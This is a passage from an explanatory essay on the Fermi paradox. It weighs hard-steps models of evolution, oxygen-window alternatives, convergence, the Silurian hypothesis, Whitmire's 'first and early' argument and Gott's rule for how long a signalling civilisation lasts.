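|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sun's lifetime, as Carter assumed in 1983 | about 1 |
| 1.3 | Longest of the older climate estimates | 3.5 |
| 1.0 | Typical older climate estimate | 4.5 |
| 1.6 to 1.86 | Graham and colleagues | 2.8 to 2.4 |
| 1.8 | Haqq-Misra and Wolf | 2.5 |

Graham and colleagues note that a longer habitable future for Earth implies fewer hard steps. It also means that we arrived less late, so there is less need for hard steps to explain our timing. If Earth has 1.8 billion habitable years left, a model with three hard steps fits best, but it makes the date of our arrival only 1.5 times as probable as a model with one step does.

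### Waiting times from the fossil record

Earlier researchers assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, instead fixed the list of transitions and used the date of each to estimate how long it would typically take.

"The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare" (2021) models four transitions that intelligent life on Earth required and whose difficulty is unknown: the origin of life, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, and human language and intelligence. The paper leaves out multicellular life because that seems to have evolved independently more than 40 times. In the main version of the model, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, the transitions happened in that order 3.8, 1.8 and 1.2 billion years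 ago and in the recent past, and Earth will stay habitable for another billion years.

In their model, each transition has a constant chance per year once the previous one has happened. To correct for the observation selection effect, they divided the probability of the transitions happening when they did on Earth by the probability that all of them would happen while Earth was habitable, much as Spiegel and Turner had done for the origin of life.

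Their prior gave equal probability to every order of magnitude of the average wait, from about five minutes, roughly the time fast-growing bacteria need to divide, to 10¹⁹ years. The table gives the probability, before and after using the dates, that a planet like Earth has more than a given chance of completing all the transitions.

| Transitions included | Chance above 1 in 100 | Chance above 1 in a trillion | Chance above 1 in 10²⁴ |
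|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% | 94% → 68% |
| Also cells with a nucleus | 27% → 0.2% | 51% → 6% | 84% → 30% |
| Also sexual reproduction | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% | 71% → 11% |

When all four transitions are included, there is an 89 per cent probability that the chance of a technological species arising on a given planet is below 1 in 10²⁴. We would then probably be the only such species in the observable universe.

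Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that the most probable wait for each transition is close to the one observed, and that much shorter waits are very unlikely. Longer waits become somewhat less probable at first, but the probability then levels off instead of falling to zero, so a wait of a trillion years fits the fossil record as well as a wait of a billion trillion. They therefore do not give a single expected waiting time for each transition, because it cannot be estimated from the dates.

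The upper limit of the prior largely determines how rare intelligence appears to be. Take a transition that took a billion years on Earth. The dates rule out average waits shorter than about 300 million years, but the prior still spans about ten and a half orders of magnitude above that, more than nine of them longer than Earth's habitable life. For the three-transition model to give even a 10 per cent probability that intelligence had a better than 1 in 10 chance of evolving, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have to cap the average wait at 40 billion years, which they think is unrealistically strict.

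They allow for enormous waits because a transition might need many rare changes to occur in the right combination. They compare this to a protein chain of 300 units, which could take more than 10²⁸⁵ shapes. Folding by random search would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold in seconds because evolution has selected sequences that guide the chain to its final shape, but no such selection existed before life began. The comparison shows that very long waits are possible, and also how wrong an estimate can be when it assumes a random search and an easier route exists.

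### Is evolution's pace tied to the star?

Carter's argument needs the typical time and the available time to be independent. In 1999 Livio, in *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?*, described a process that could link them. Ultraviolet light damages proteins and genetic material, so life on land may have to wait for an ozone layer, which needs oxygen. In Livio's model the oxygen comes at first from water vapour that ultraviolet light splits apart. Smaller stars live longer but emit less ultraviolet, so oxygen builds up more slowly on their planets. Writing τ for the time that land life takes to appear and τ* for the star's lifetime, Livio obtained

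$$\frac{\tau}{\tau_*} \approx 0.4 \left(\frac{\tau_*}{\tau_\odot}\right)^{1.7}$$

where τ⊙ is the Sun's lifetime. Around a star that lives for 5 billion years, land life would need only about 0.6 billion. Around one that lives for 17 billion, it would need the star's entire life. Long-lived stars are more numerous, so most civilisations would orbit stars near that limit and find that evolution had used up much of the available time. They would see Carter's coincidence however common civilisations were.

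Livio presented the model only as proof that such a link could exist, and its details now look doubtful, since Mills and colleagues describe photosynthesis as the only considerable source of oxygen in Earth's air. Livio also conceded that if planets around similar stars varied enough, the link would disappear and Carter's argument would stand.

Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević (2009) challenge the assumption differently in *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium*, arguing that disasters such as gamma-ray bursts (enormous stellar explosions) have repeatedly set life back across much of the Galaxy. By one calculation, a burst could kill complex life up to 46,000 light years away. Bursts have become rarer, so many planets may only recently have had a long enough quiet period for intelligence to evolve, in which case Earth would be, in their words, "rare in time, not in space".

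One test of this idea simulated a Galaxy with a million habitable planets, each given a random evolutionary timescale of between 100 million and 10¹⁶ years. Each burst could reset a planet's progress to zero. When resets were likely, intelligence appeared in waves, with many planets reaching it at similar times. *On The Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology* (2007) had found the same effect in simple models, but only when the events were destructive enough.

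Earth's history gives little support to the idea that gamma-ray bursts delayed technology by resetting evolution. Cells with a nucleus have survived here for at least 1.6 billion years, so no disaster in that time forced evolution to start over. A burst might have delayed the last stages by killing animals, but the long waits before complex cells and sex evolved would still need another explanation. The idea may apply better to planets nearer the centre of the Galaxy, where stars are more crowded.

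### A window that opened late

Mills and colleagues, including the astronomers Adam Frank and Jason Wright, give the kind of reason Carter found hard to think of. In their model, evolution had no hard steps, and each transition happened reasonably soon after Earth's surface became suitable for it, so humans arrived late because the planet became suitable for them late.

Their main example is oxygen. The air had almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and it reached roughly today's level only 420 to 400 million years ago.

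| Transition | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level | When the air first held enough |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with a nucleus | 0.001 to 0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | 0.1 to 1% (disputed) | Disputed, but not before about 2.4 billion years ago |
| Humans | 53 to 59% | Reliably from about 400 million years ago |
| Fire in the open air | About 88% | About the same time as for humans |

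The figure for humans comes from the highest places where people live permanently. Without fire, a species could hardly smelt metal or build engines, so industrial technology has been possible for only about the last 9 per cent of Earth's history.

The hard-steps calculation changes greatly if the window opens 400 million years ago. Technology then arrived 29 per cent of the way through the window if another billion years remain, or 18 per cent if 1.8 billion remain. A single hard step would be complete that early in 29 or 18 per cent of successful cases, and two hard steps in only 8 or 3 per cent. The timing since then therefore fits one hard step or none.

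Carter had already answered a similar argument in 2007. He argued that because organisms produced the oxygen, its rise was part of evolution and may itself have been a hard step or the result of one. He favoured a proposal by the palaeontologist J. William Schopf that sexual reproduction led to a greater variety of organisms, and that the burial of their remains locked away more carbon and left more oxygen in the air. Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis had evolved, the rise of oxygen may only have been a matter of time, since some models of Earth's chemistry produce it without any unlikely trigger. They accept that if the rise of oxygen was unlikely, the hard-steps argument would still hold, but with a geological event as the hard step.

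Photosynthesis that releases oxygen is therefore essential to their case, and lack of oxygen cannot explain when it evolved. The early oceans may have been above 70 °C, too hot for the bacteria that carry it out, but many climate models put them at 0 to 40 °C. If this kind of photosynthesis was a hard step, the predictable history that followed still depended on a lucky start.

A late window also leaves part of Carter's coincidence unexplained. Even if oxygen took 4 billion years to build up for purely geological reasons, it is surprising that it did so shortly before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable. Mills and colleagues suggest that oxygen may rise much faster on some planets than it did here, and too slowly or not at all on others. Observers would then exist only where it rose in time, which is Carter's selection effect with geology in place of biology. The newer climate models help their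 case, because with 1.8 billion years left the timing looks less surprising.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of the oxygen explanation. They assumed that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen was plentiful, about 0.8 billion years ago on their dates, and that intelligence could not evolve before land vertebrates, about 0.34 billion years ago. These assumptions made quick transitions much more probable, but the analysis still gave more than 60 per cent probability to a chance below 1 in a trillion. If a step could only start late, its late arrival is not evidence that it was slow, but the step may still have been improbable.

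### Steps that only look unique

Biologists usually take a transition that seems to have happened only once to be improbable, but Mills and colleagues offer other explanations. One is that the transition happened several times and all but one of the resulting lineages died out. Algae and land plants, for example, descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know they had existed.

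Tipler and his fellow physicist John Barrow had tried to guard against this mistake in 1986. They argued that a trait built from many genes would leave traces in its bearers' descendants even if the trait itself disappeared. Their argument doesn't help when the whole lineage has died out.

A lineage that makes an evolutionary transition may also prevent others from repeating it. The first cells to release oxygen may have outcompeted any rivals that were starting to do the same. By adding oxygen to the air, they also destroyed the conditions in which life had begun, so a new origin of life would now be much harder. Such a transition would look unique even if it had been likely.

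These explanations weaken the inference from uniqueness to improbability, but they are not evidence that the steps were easy. The lost lineages are hypothetical for most of the five candidate steps, and *Paulinella* repeated a transition that is not among them. Mills and colleagues say that they have not refuted the hard-steps model and offer theirs as a testable alternative. So far, their model has not displaced the older one. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) discusses both models together in a study of two possible bottlenecks, the genetic code and symbolic language. These are close to the two steps that Carter originally proposed.

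### What each side predicts

The two models make different predictions about the atmospheres of Earth-like planets, which astronomers are beginning to study. Mills and colleagues set out most of the possibilities, and Carter described the case in which only later steps are hard.

| If the hard steps include | Astronomers should find |
|---|---|
| The origin of life | Few atmospheres with signs of life |
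| Photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen | Many atmospheres like early Earth's, but few rich in oxygen |
| Only later steps, such as complex cells or intelligence | Many planets with photosynthetic life, but few with technology |
| Nothing | Atmospheres like those of each stage of Earth's history, depending on the planet's age, and technosignatures on many old planets |

Technosignatures are remotely detectable signs of technology, such as radio signals or industrial gases. Finding oxygen on many planets would support Mills and colleagues' view, but it would fit the third row of the table as well as the fourth. It could not show that intelligence usually follows.

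Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also predict that something makes planets around red dwarfs at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life than Earth. Red dwarfs shine for about a trillion years, roughly 200 times as long as Earth stays habitable, and the chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available. If their planets were as suitable as Earth, each would be 40,000 times as likely as Earth to complete two hard steps, and 1.6 billion times as likely to complete four. Nearly all observers should then live around red dwarfs, but we do not. If astronomers found that these planets were as habitable as Earth, that would be strong evidence against the hard-steps model. Finding that they were much less habitable would support it only weakly, because flares could make them uninhabitable whether or not evolution has hard steps.

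Biologists could test the model on Earth by looking for an easy way for one of the transitions to happen, or for evidence that it happened twice. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that a second independent case would rule out extremely long waits for that transition, whereas an earlier date would rule out much less. Even fossils of complex cells from 3 billion years ago, more than a billion years older than the accepted ones, would not rule out an average wait of over a trillion years.

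## Would technology arise again on Earth?

If humans died out tomorrow, complex cells, sex and animals would still exist, so a second technological species would need to repeat only the last part of the path that led to us. Whether that would happen is a narrower question than whether technology arises on other planets, and Earth offers more evidence about it.

Radio technology has arisen only once on Earth. Each of the billions of species in Mayr's count may have been a separate chance for it to arise, in which case a second success would be unlikely. Or the first species to develop it may have prevented others from doing so, as Mills and colleagues suggest for several earlier evolutionary transitions.

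Pre-emption can explain why no second technological species has appeared since humans took over, but not why none appeared before. According to *Implication of our technological species being first and early* (Whitmire 2017), the first four-legged land animals appeared about 360 million years ago, and Earth should stay cool enough for people for another 1.3 billion years. Suppose that technology arises at random among land animals and nothing pre-empts it. If the average wait is 360 million years, there is a 97 per cent chance of at least one more technological species in the time left. If the average wait is a trillion years, the chance is about 0.1 per cent. After allowing for the selection effect, the date of our own arrival favours the shorter wait by only 1.7 to 1, so better evidence has to come from other animals and from human history.

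### What evolution repeats

Useful traits often evolve more than once in separate lineages, which biologists call convergence. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved flight, and eyes have evolved dozens of times. Both marsupials and placental mammals produced sabre-toothed predators.

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has argued extensively from such cases. In *Life's solution* (Conway Morris, 2004), he treats brains, tools and even culture as likely results of evolution, and suggests that we see no counterparts because Earth-like planets are rare. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that evolution is "remarkably predictable" because convergence is everywhere. Later, in the University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET so where is he*, he thought that beings like us should have evolved on other Earth-like planets and found their absence baffling: "We should not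 be alone, but we are."

His main opponent was the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* recounts how Gould imagined rewinding the history of life by 600 million years and letting it run again. He expected a completely different outcome, because chance decided which of the early animal body plans survived. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence*, a study of fish in extreme habitats, treats both chance and repetition as well established and instead examines when evolution repeats itself.

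The abilities behind technology are uncommon but not unique to humans. Crows and octopuses use tools, and wolves, dogs and monkeys can follow another animal's gaze. Mills and colleagues cite a comparative study that found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other animals. Whitmire writes that high general intelligence evolved separately in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes. The ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans split about 500,000 years ago, and he thinks both then evolved brains capable of modern technology.

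Lineweaver rejects the idea that such cases show a general trend. He calls it the "Planet of the Apes Hypothesis", after the film in which apes take over the role that humans have vacated. Frank Drake had told him that brains grew steadily more capable throughout the fossil record, even through mass extinctions. Lineweaver replies that this trend comes from choosing a trait in which we are extreme and tracing it back through our own ancestors. An elephant that plotted nose length in the same way would also find a steady rise. Most lineages that split from ours kept roughly the same brain size relative to their bodies, just as most of the elephant's relatives kept short noses. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* also finds only weak evidence for a general trend towards intelligence, and notes that random drift might explain it.

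Birds, dolphins and some other mammals evolved larger brains after their ancestors separated from ours. Lineweaver doubts that these cases are independent. All animals shared about 3.5 billion years of ancestry before their lineages split, and lineages that evolved eyes separately inherited the same light-sensitive proteins and many of the same genes. Dolphins and humans had a common ancestor about 85 million years ago that already had a head and a small brain. Both lineages enlarged a brain they had inherited from that ancestor, so the similar result does not mean that life on another planet, without that inheritance, would also evolve larger brains.

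Shared ancestry is a good objection to Conway Morris's claim about other planets. But any successor to humans on Earth would share that ancestry, so if it makes large brains easier to evolve again, a repeat here becomes more likely. Shared ancestry also weakens Whitmire's use of the Neanderthals, because their similarity to us after only 500,000 years apart is little evidence of what a crow or an octopus might become.

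Large brains alone have not been enough to produce technology. Dolphins have had theirs for about 20 million years, but Lineweaver points out that an animal without hands that lives underwater may be unable to build a radio telescope, or uninterested in doing so. The octopus lineage separated from ours about 600 million years ago and has not come close to developing technology either. Still, if we count only lineages with large brains or frequent tool use, technology has arisen in one of perhaps half a dozen, a much higher rate than one in billions of species. Which count is appropriate depends on whether the difficult step was evolving such a brain or using it to develop technology, and we cannot determine that from the animals alive today.

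### The woodpecker test

To test pre-emption, the physiologist and ornithologist Jared Diamond looked for a trait that had evolved only once. In *The rise and fall of the third chimpanzee* (1991), he chose woodpecking. A bird that can drill into live wood gets insects and sap all year and a safe, clean nest hole. Other animals have most of the traits it needs: parrots have strong bills, creepers have stiff tails that brace them against bark, and anteaters have long, sticky tongues. Yet woodpeckers evolved only once, about 50 million years ago.

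Woodpeckers rarely cross wide stretches of water and never reached Australia and New Guinea, New Zealand or Madagascar. No other animal on these land masses evolved to drill into live wood, even though marsupials in Australia and New Guinea evolved into equivalents of moles, cats, wolves and anteaters. The closest equivalents are a striped possum, which rips open dead wood and extracts insects with a very long finger, and Madagascar's aye-aye, a primate that does much the same. Woodpeckers therefore can't have driven out their rivals there, as Old World cats, dogs and weasels did to South America's carnivorous mammals.

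Diamond concluded that even an obviously useful way of life may never evolve a second time, and that radio, which does far less for an animal's food supply, must be much less likely to evolve. The evidence is modest. If woodpecking had an even chance of evolving on each land mass, it would be absent from all three one time in eight, and if the chance were one in three, 30 per cent of the time. Its absence shows that useful traits are not inevitable, but it does not show that woodpecking is extremely improbable.

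We can run the same test on technology. By Diamond's dates, people reached Australia about 50,000 years ago and the Americas about 11,000 years ago, though archaeologists now favour an earlier date for the Americas. Before then, neither continent had a technological species to prevent another from arising, yet none arose, although South America had clever monkeys. This rules out a quick and reliable path from mammals to radio, but it is much weaker evidence against a slow one. If a technological species took 360 million years to arise on average, a continent left alone for 50 million years would still have an 87 per cent chance of not producing one.

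Diamond also noted that no other animal, living or fossil, had even a primitive radio, and that an alien visiting in 1800 would have seen no prospect of one. This test is too strict, because radio is a product of accumulated culture and has no biological precursors. Diamond anticipated the objection and looked instead for animals that combine intelligence with dexterity. He noted that dolphins are smart and spiders are dexterous, but he found a little of both only in chimpanzees and bonobos, and considered neither species very successful. Mills and colleagues' examples of tool use in crows and octopuses suggest that his list was too short.

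### Farming several times, industry once

On the shorter timescale of human history, people in several parts of the world, including the Middle East, China and the Americas, began farming independently, while industry arose once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and spread from there.

The repeated origins of farming are good evidence that it was a likely step for humans in the right conditions. Populations in the Old World and the Americas had no contact with each other, yet both began to farm within a few thousand years of each other, after a far longer period in which nobody did. A commenter on *Fermi paradox of human past, and corresponding x-risks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions signs of small-scale grain cultivation 23,000 years ago, during the last ice age, and suggests that the warmer climate afterwards, more than any new idea, set off farming in both hemispheres. That would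 mean farming was an easy step once the climate allowed it.

Industry arose independently only once, but this does not show that it was especially hard to develop. The first industrial society's methods spread to most of the world in under two centuries, through trade, imitation and empire, which left other societies little time to industrialise on their own. If two isolated societies would each have industrialised at a random time within the same 5,000 years, there is only about an 8 per cent chance that they would have done so within 200 years of each other. In the other 92 per cent of cases, industry would have reached the later society from outside before it could invent its own.

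Conquest also ended the best independent trial before industry began. The Maya had invented writing on their own, and the Spanish destroyed their civilisation. Diamond describes how groups with denser farming populations, standing armies and resistance to disease repeatedly displaced others, and how centralised states have erased much of the world's cultural diversity in the past 5,000 years. He attributes these outcomes to circumstances rather than ability, since New Guineans whose parents used stone tools now fly aeroplanes. The two remaining trials, a connected Eurasian network that reached industry and an American one that conquest interrupted, are too few to give a useful success rate.

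A successor might also find industry harder to start because we have burned the most accessible fuel. Whitmire thinks a new species could begin with wood, go straight to water, wind and solar power, and get its iron from the steel in our highways and skyscrapers. Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed. One thought that Earth would be too hot for complex life before new coal and oil had formed. Another replied that coal did not fully replace wood until late in the industrial revolution, and a third that wood would soon run out. Nobody has tested the question, which matters more for a restart by human survivors than for a new species tens of millions of years from now.

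### Are we the first?

Counting only one technological species on Earth assumes that no earlier species had industry. In *The Silurian Hypothesis* (2018), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank asked what an earlier industrial species would have left behind if it had lived at some time in the roughly 400 million years since complex life spread on land. They named the hypothesis that such a species existed after intelligent reptiles in the television series *Doctor Who*. The astronomer Jason Wright considered the same problem for the whole Solar System, including early Venus and Mars, in *Prior Indigenous Technological Species* (2017). The table combines the estimates for Earth from both papers.

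| Trace | How long it would last or stay findable |
|---|---|
| Exposed buildings and metal | Centuries to millennia, or tens of thousands of years for the largest stone structures |
| Objects in ice, tar or dry caves | Tens of thousands of years |
| Mining scars and missing ore | Perhaps millions of years |
| Manufactured objects or fossils of their makers | Unlikely to be found after about 4 million years |
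| Chemical traces in ocean-floor sediment | Up to about 170 million years, the age of the oldest surviving sediment |
| Plutonium-244 from a nuclear war | Half of it decays every 81 million years |
| Altered isotope ratios from nuclear activity | Almost indefinitely, unless the rock sinks into the mantle |

Direct finds can rule out an earlier industrial species for only about the last 1 per cent of the time since complex life spread on land. Few animals become fossils. Palaeontologists have only a few thousand nearly complete dinosaurs from the entire age of dinosaurs, so a species that existed for as short a time as ours might be missing from the fossil record. Cities cover less than 1 per cent of Earth's surface, so the chance of drilling into the remains of one is very small.

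Chemical traces would be more widespread but would form only a thin layer. Deep-sea sediment builds up by a few centimetres per thousand years at best, so 300 years of industry would leave about a centimetre. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) gives the same thickness for all our pollution so far, and recommends looking for plastics in old sediments and for signs of large-scale mining. The layer would contain unusual ratios of carbon and nitrogen isotopes, extra metals and evidence of a sudden change in animal species, including the spread of rats and cats around the world.

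Most of these changes also have natural causes. Around 56 million years ago, a large amount of carbon entered the air and oceans, perhaps in less than 5,000 years. The world warmed by 5 to 7 °C, many deep-sea species died out, and metals increased in the sediments. Schmidt and Frank found that almost all the known changes from this event are similar in direction and size to those humans are causing. The most likely cause of the event is magma that heated carbon-rich sediments. Geologists cannot date such events precisely enough to tell whether the carbon arrived over a few centuries or a few thousand years, so the speed of the release alone would not reveal an industrial cause.

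Plastics, synthetic chemicals and plutonium would be far more distinctive, but another species might never have made them. Schmidt and Frank also point out that a civilisation has to use resources sustainably to last, and that doing so leaves a fainter trace. Wright, however, thinks geologists would probably have noticed a species with an impact like ours. He and Schmidt and Frank disagree mainly about how closely anyone has looked. Geologists have examined several of these old layers for signs of asteroid impacts, but Schmidt and Frank still recommend a systematic search for industrial by-products.

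Indirect evidence makes an earlier industrial species much less plausible. Such a species would probably have had large-brained relatives and ancestors over many millions of years, and some of these should have left fossils even if it did not. The brain measurements that Lineweaver uses go back 200 million years and show that the ancestors of mammals and birds had small brains for their size. This evidence is not quite conclusive, because birds pack neurons much more tightly than most mammals, and some dinosaurs may have done the same. Schmidt and Frank themselves "strongly doubt" that there was an earlier industrial civilisation, and the LessWrong post puts the chance below 1 per cent. If one did exist, it might have left clearer traces off Earth, and Wright suggests looking beneath the surfaces of the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, where there is less to destroy them.

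### Whitmire's argument from being first

Humans seem to be the first technological species on Earth. Whitmire applies the principle of mediocrity and assumes that we are typical of all the technological species that now exist, so most of them should also be the first on their planets. If planets usually produced several such species in succession, most of these species would not be first. He infers that a technological species typically ruins its planet's biosphere when it dies out, which leaves no time for another to evolve.

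To estimate how many successors Earth could otherwise have had, Whitmire divides the whole period in which technology could evolve by the time it took to appear. If t is the time it took and 1.3 billion years remain, the number of opportunities is

$$N = \frac{t + 1.3\ \text{billion}}{t}$$

Counting from the first four-legged land animals, 360 million years ago, gives 4.6 opportunities. Counting from the first relatives of primates, 60 million years ago, gives about 23. Call the hypothesis of ruin H. If H is true, every technological species is the first on its planet. If it is false, Whitmire takes the chance of being first to be 1/N. Bayes' rule then gives

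$$P(H \mid \text{first}) = \frac{P(H)}{P(H) + (1 - P(H))/N}$$

With a prior of one half, the probability of H is 0.82 for 4.6 opportunities and 0.96 for 23, but these values depend strongly on the prior.

| Prior probability of H | With 4.6 opportunities | With 23 opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The idea that a technological species would prevent any successor from arising on Earth is hard to defend, because it requires an extraordinary catastrophe. Whitmire calculates that if only humans died out and the great apes survived, there could be about 187 further opportunities for a technological species to evolve, one every 7 million years. Even if all land life died, there would be time for four or five. To prevent a successor, a species would have to destroy nearly all oxygen-breathing life and set evolution back about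 2.5 billion years. The worst extinction on record, 252 million years ago, killed about 96 per cent of marine species, and life recovered within 5 to 30 million years. Whitmire suggests that photosynthesis might collapse and the oxygen slowly run out, but acknowledges that people would die long before it was gone, so some feedback would have to continue the process without them.

The argument also depends on which species we compare ourselves with. A commenter on the LessWrong post, which makes a similar inference, objected that every planet with civilisations has a first one, whose members will always wonder why they are first. In a follow-up letter, *Implication of our technological species being first and early*, Whitmire (2018) accepts that we are typical by definition if we compare ourselves only with other first species. He considers that comparison true but uninteresting and prefers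 to compare us with all technological species.

Under the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers, our being the first technological species on Earth is no evidence about whether others will follow. Suppose there are 1,000 planets. If every technological species ruins its planet, there are 1,000 such species and all are first. If each planet instead has five in succession, there are 5,000 species, of which 1,000 are first. Whitmire's argument relies on a randomly chosen species being five times as likely to be first in the former case. But the number of species in our position is 1,000 in both cases, so weighting the hypotheses by that number leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

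Whitmire also excludes two rival explanations. One is that technology is so improbable that it rarely arises even once. He dismisses this because we would then expect to find ourselves near the end of the period when land animals can live, and we are only 4 to 22 per cent of the way through. But a single hard step is as likely to come early in the period as late, so the chance of it coming this early is also 4 to 22 per cent. Whitmire gives the same chance of being first to a species on a planet with many technological species, because both chances equal 1/N.

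The other rival explanation is that the first technological species survives and prevents others from evolving. The table compares all four explanations. For cases where technology arises easily, it uses Whitmire's assumption that a technological species appears at every opportunity.

| Explanation | Chance of being first | Chance of arriving this early | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology is easy, and each species ruins its planet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
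| Technology is easy, and the planet recovers each time | 1/N | 1 | 1/N |
| Technology needs one very improbable step | 1 | 1/N | 1/N |
| Technology is easy, and the first species lasts and prevents others | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we consider the first three explanations equally likely beforehand, the probability of ruin rises to between 70 and 92 per cent, and that of the improbable step falls to between 15 and 4 per cent. The evidence therefore lowers the odds of the improbable step relative to ruin by a factor of 4.6 to 23, but does not exclude it. Someone who began by thinking it ten times as likely as ruin would still consider it about twice as likely with 4.6 opportunities, though less than half as likely with 23. The factor of 23 is questionable because the count begins with the ancestors of the species that succeeded. If two improbable steps were needed within the period, the chance of such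 an early arrival would fall to 5 per cent or less.

The evidence cannot distinguish ruin from a first species that lasts and pre-empts others. If all four explanations start out equally likely, these two each end up with a probability of only 41 to 48 per cent, and the lasting species requires no catastrophe. Whitmire rules out the lasting species on other grounds, because our technology is only about a century old and, if we are typical, few technological species can be much older.

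## How long does a signalling phase last?

The century of signalling that Whitmire relies on is the only direct evidence about L, the average length of the signalling phase. Because our phase has not ended, the century is only a minimum for its length, not an estimate of L.

Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, calculated how much such a minimum can reveal. They assumed that civilisations face a constant risk of ending each year and last τ years on average, so the chance that one reaches an age of A years is

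$$e^{-A/\tau}$$

The chance that a signalling phase reaches 100 years is less than 1 per cent if the average is 20 years, 37 per cent if it is 100, and 90 per cent if it is 1,000. If the average is a million or a billion years, the chance is practically 100 per cent. Our century of signalling is therefore evidence against averages of a few decades, but it favours an average of a billion years over a thousand by a factor of only 1.1.

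To get an estimate from this, Kipping and colleagues chose a standard prior intended to be neutral and, as an example, a maximum of 10 billion years. The most probable average is then 200 years, twice the present age of our own signalling phase, while the expected value is about 3.3 billion years. The expected value is so large because the prior gives 90 per cent of the probability to averages above 100 million years before anyone looks at the evidence.

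### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought that age alone could give a better answer. He had the idea at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old, as the physicist Carlton Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). Gott reasoned that his visit did not come at a special moment in the Wall's history, so there was an even chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's lifetime. At the start of that half, the time remaining is three times the time elapsed, and at the end it is a third of it. He therefore gave the Wall an even chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it came down 20 years after his visit.

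Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, uses the middle 95 per cent instead, which gives a future between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. For a signalling phase that has lasted 100 years, the range is about 2.6 to 3,900 further years. More generally, the chance that something lasts at least Y times as long again as it already has is

$$\frac{1}{1+Y}$$

We would then have a 50 per cent chance of signalling for at least another 100 years, a 1 per cent chance of at least another 9,900, and about a 0.01 per cent chance of at least another million.

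Gott tested the rule on the 313 heads of state and government in power on 27 May 1993, the day he published it. By 2003, 295 had left office within the predicted range, 17 had fallen outside it, and one case was still open.

The result depends on which age we use. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, and Gott's range for the species is 5,100 to 7.8 million further years. The rule gives even odds that humans will last at least another 200,000 years and that signalling will last at least another 100. Gott made the same comparison for spaceflight and warned that the space programme might end long before the species does. Whether the shorter estimate is reasonable for radio depends on whether signalling is more like a programme people can cancel or a skill they will keep for as long as they exist.

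In a follow-up paper, Caves (2008) showed that Gott's rule holds for something we know to be in progress but whose age we do not know. Once we learn its age, we should rule out all shorter lifetimes and keep the relative probabilities we had already given to the rest. To illustrate this, he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living that long, so Gott could have expected to win $3,000 in total. Gott declined, and all six dogs died too soon for him to have won any of the bets.

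Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and that the rule works for a dog picked at random. He is right about the whole sample, but that doesn't help someone who knows their dog is twelve. We are in the same position, because we know the age of our signalling phase.

Caves does accept the rule where nobody can identify a relevant time scale, and signalling phases may be such a case. Even then, the rule requires a prior in which the probability of a lifetime T is proportional to 1/T², so that lifetimes of thousands of years are a tenth as likely as lifetimes of hundreds, and so on upwards. If every order of magnitude up to a billion years is instead equally likely, seven orders remain after the first 100 years. The chance of our signalling ending within the next 3,900 years is then 23 per cent, compared with 97.5 per cent by Gott's rule.

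### Whitmire's argument from being early

Whitmire assumes that we are typical of existing technological species, both in being the first on their planet and in age. He takes typical to mean that our age, about 100 years, falls within the middle 95 per cent. If the ages follow a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation of about 100 years, 95 per cent of species are less than 200 years older than we are. Ages can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, so he widens the range and concludes that technological species typically last no more than about 500 years.

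If the times that species have been signalling are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, our 100 years falls within the middle 95 per cent only if that maximum is 4,000 years or less. If the maximum were a billion years, only one signalling species in 10 million would have been signalling for 100 years or less.

The figure of 500 years has little support, because the calculation assumes that the average age equals our own. The figure of 4,000 years is the same as Gott's upper limit (100 years past plus 3,900 to come), although Whitmire counts species and Gott counts moments. Counting people leads to a similar conclusion. *Odds on the Human Future* (Centauri Dreams, 2007) explains that, on Gott's principle, we probably live in one of the older and larger civilisations, because more people live in those. If ours is one of the older ones, few can have lasted much longer.

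Whitmire used to believe the opposite, and for decades he told his astronomy students that humans must be "the dumbest guys in the galaxy", because other civilisations could be millions or billions of years ahead, according to the University of Arkansas' *The Implications of Cosmic Silence*. The principle of mediocrity can support either view. If we are typical in how long our planet took to produce technology, most civilisations arose long before ours, since most planets are older. But if we are typical in how long we have had technology, most existing civilisations are young. We can be typical in both respects only if nearly all the early civilisations have died out.

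### A question that species ask while young

The main objection is that a species will have only recently acquired technology when it first asks how long technology lasts. Its technological history will then be short whether it will survive for 200 years or a billion, so it will conclude that technological species die young.

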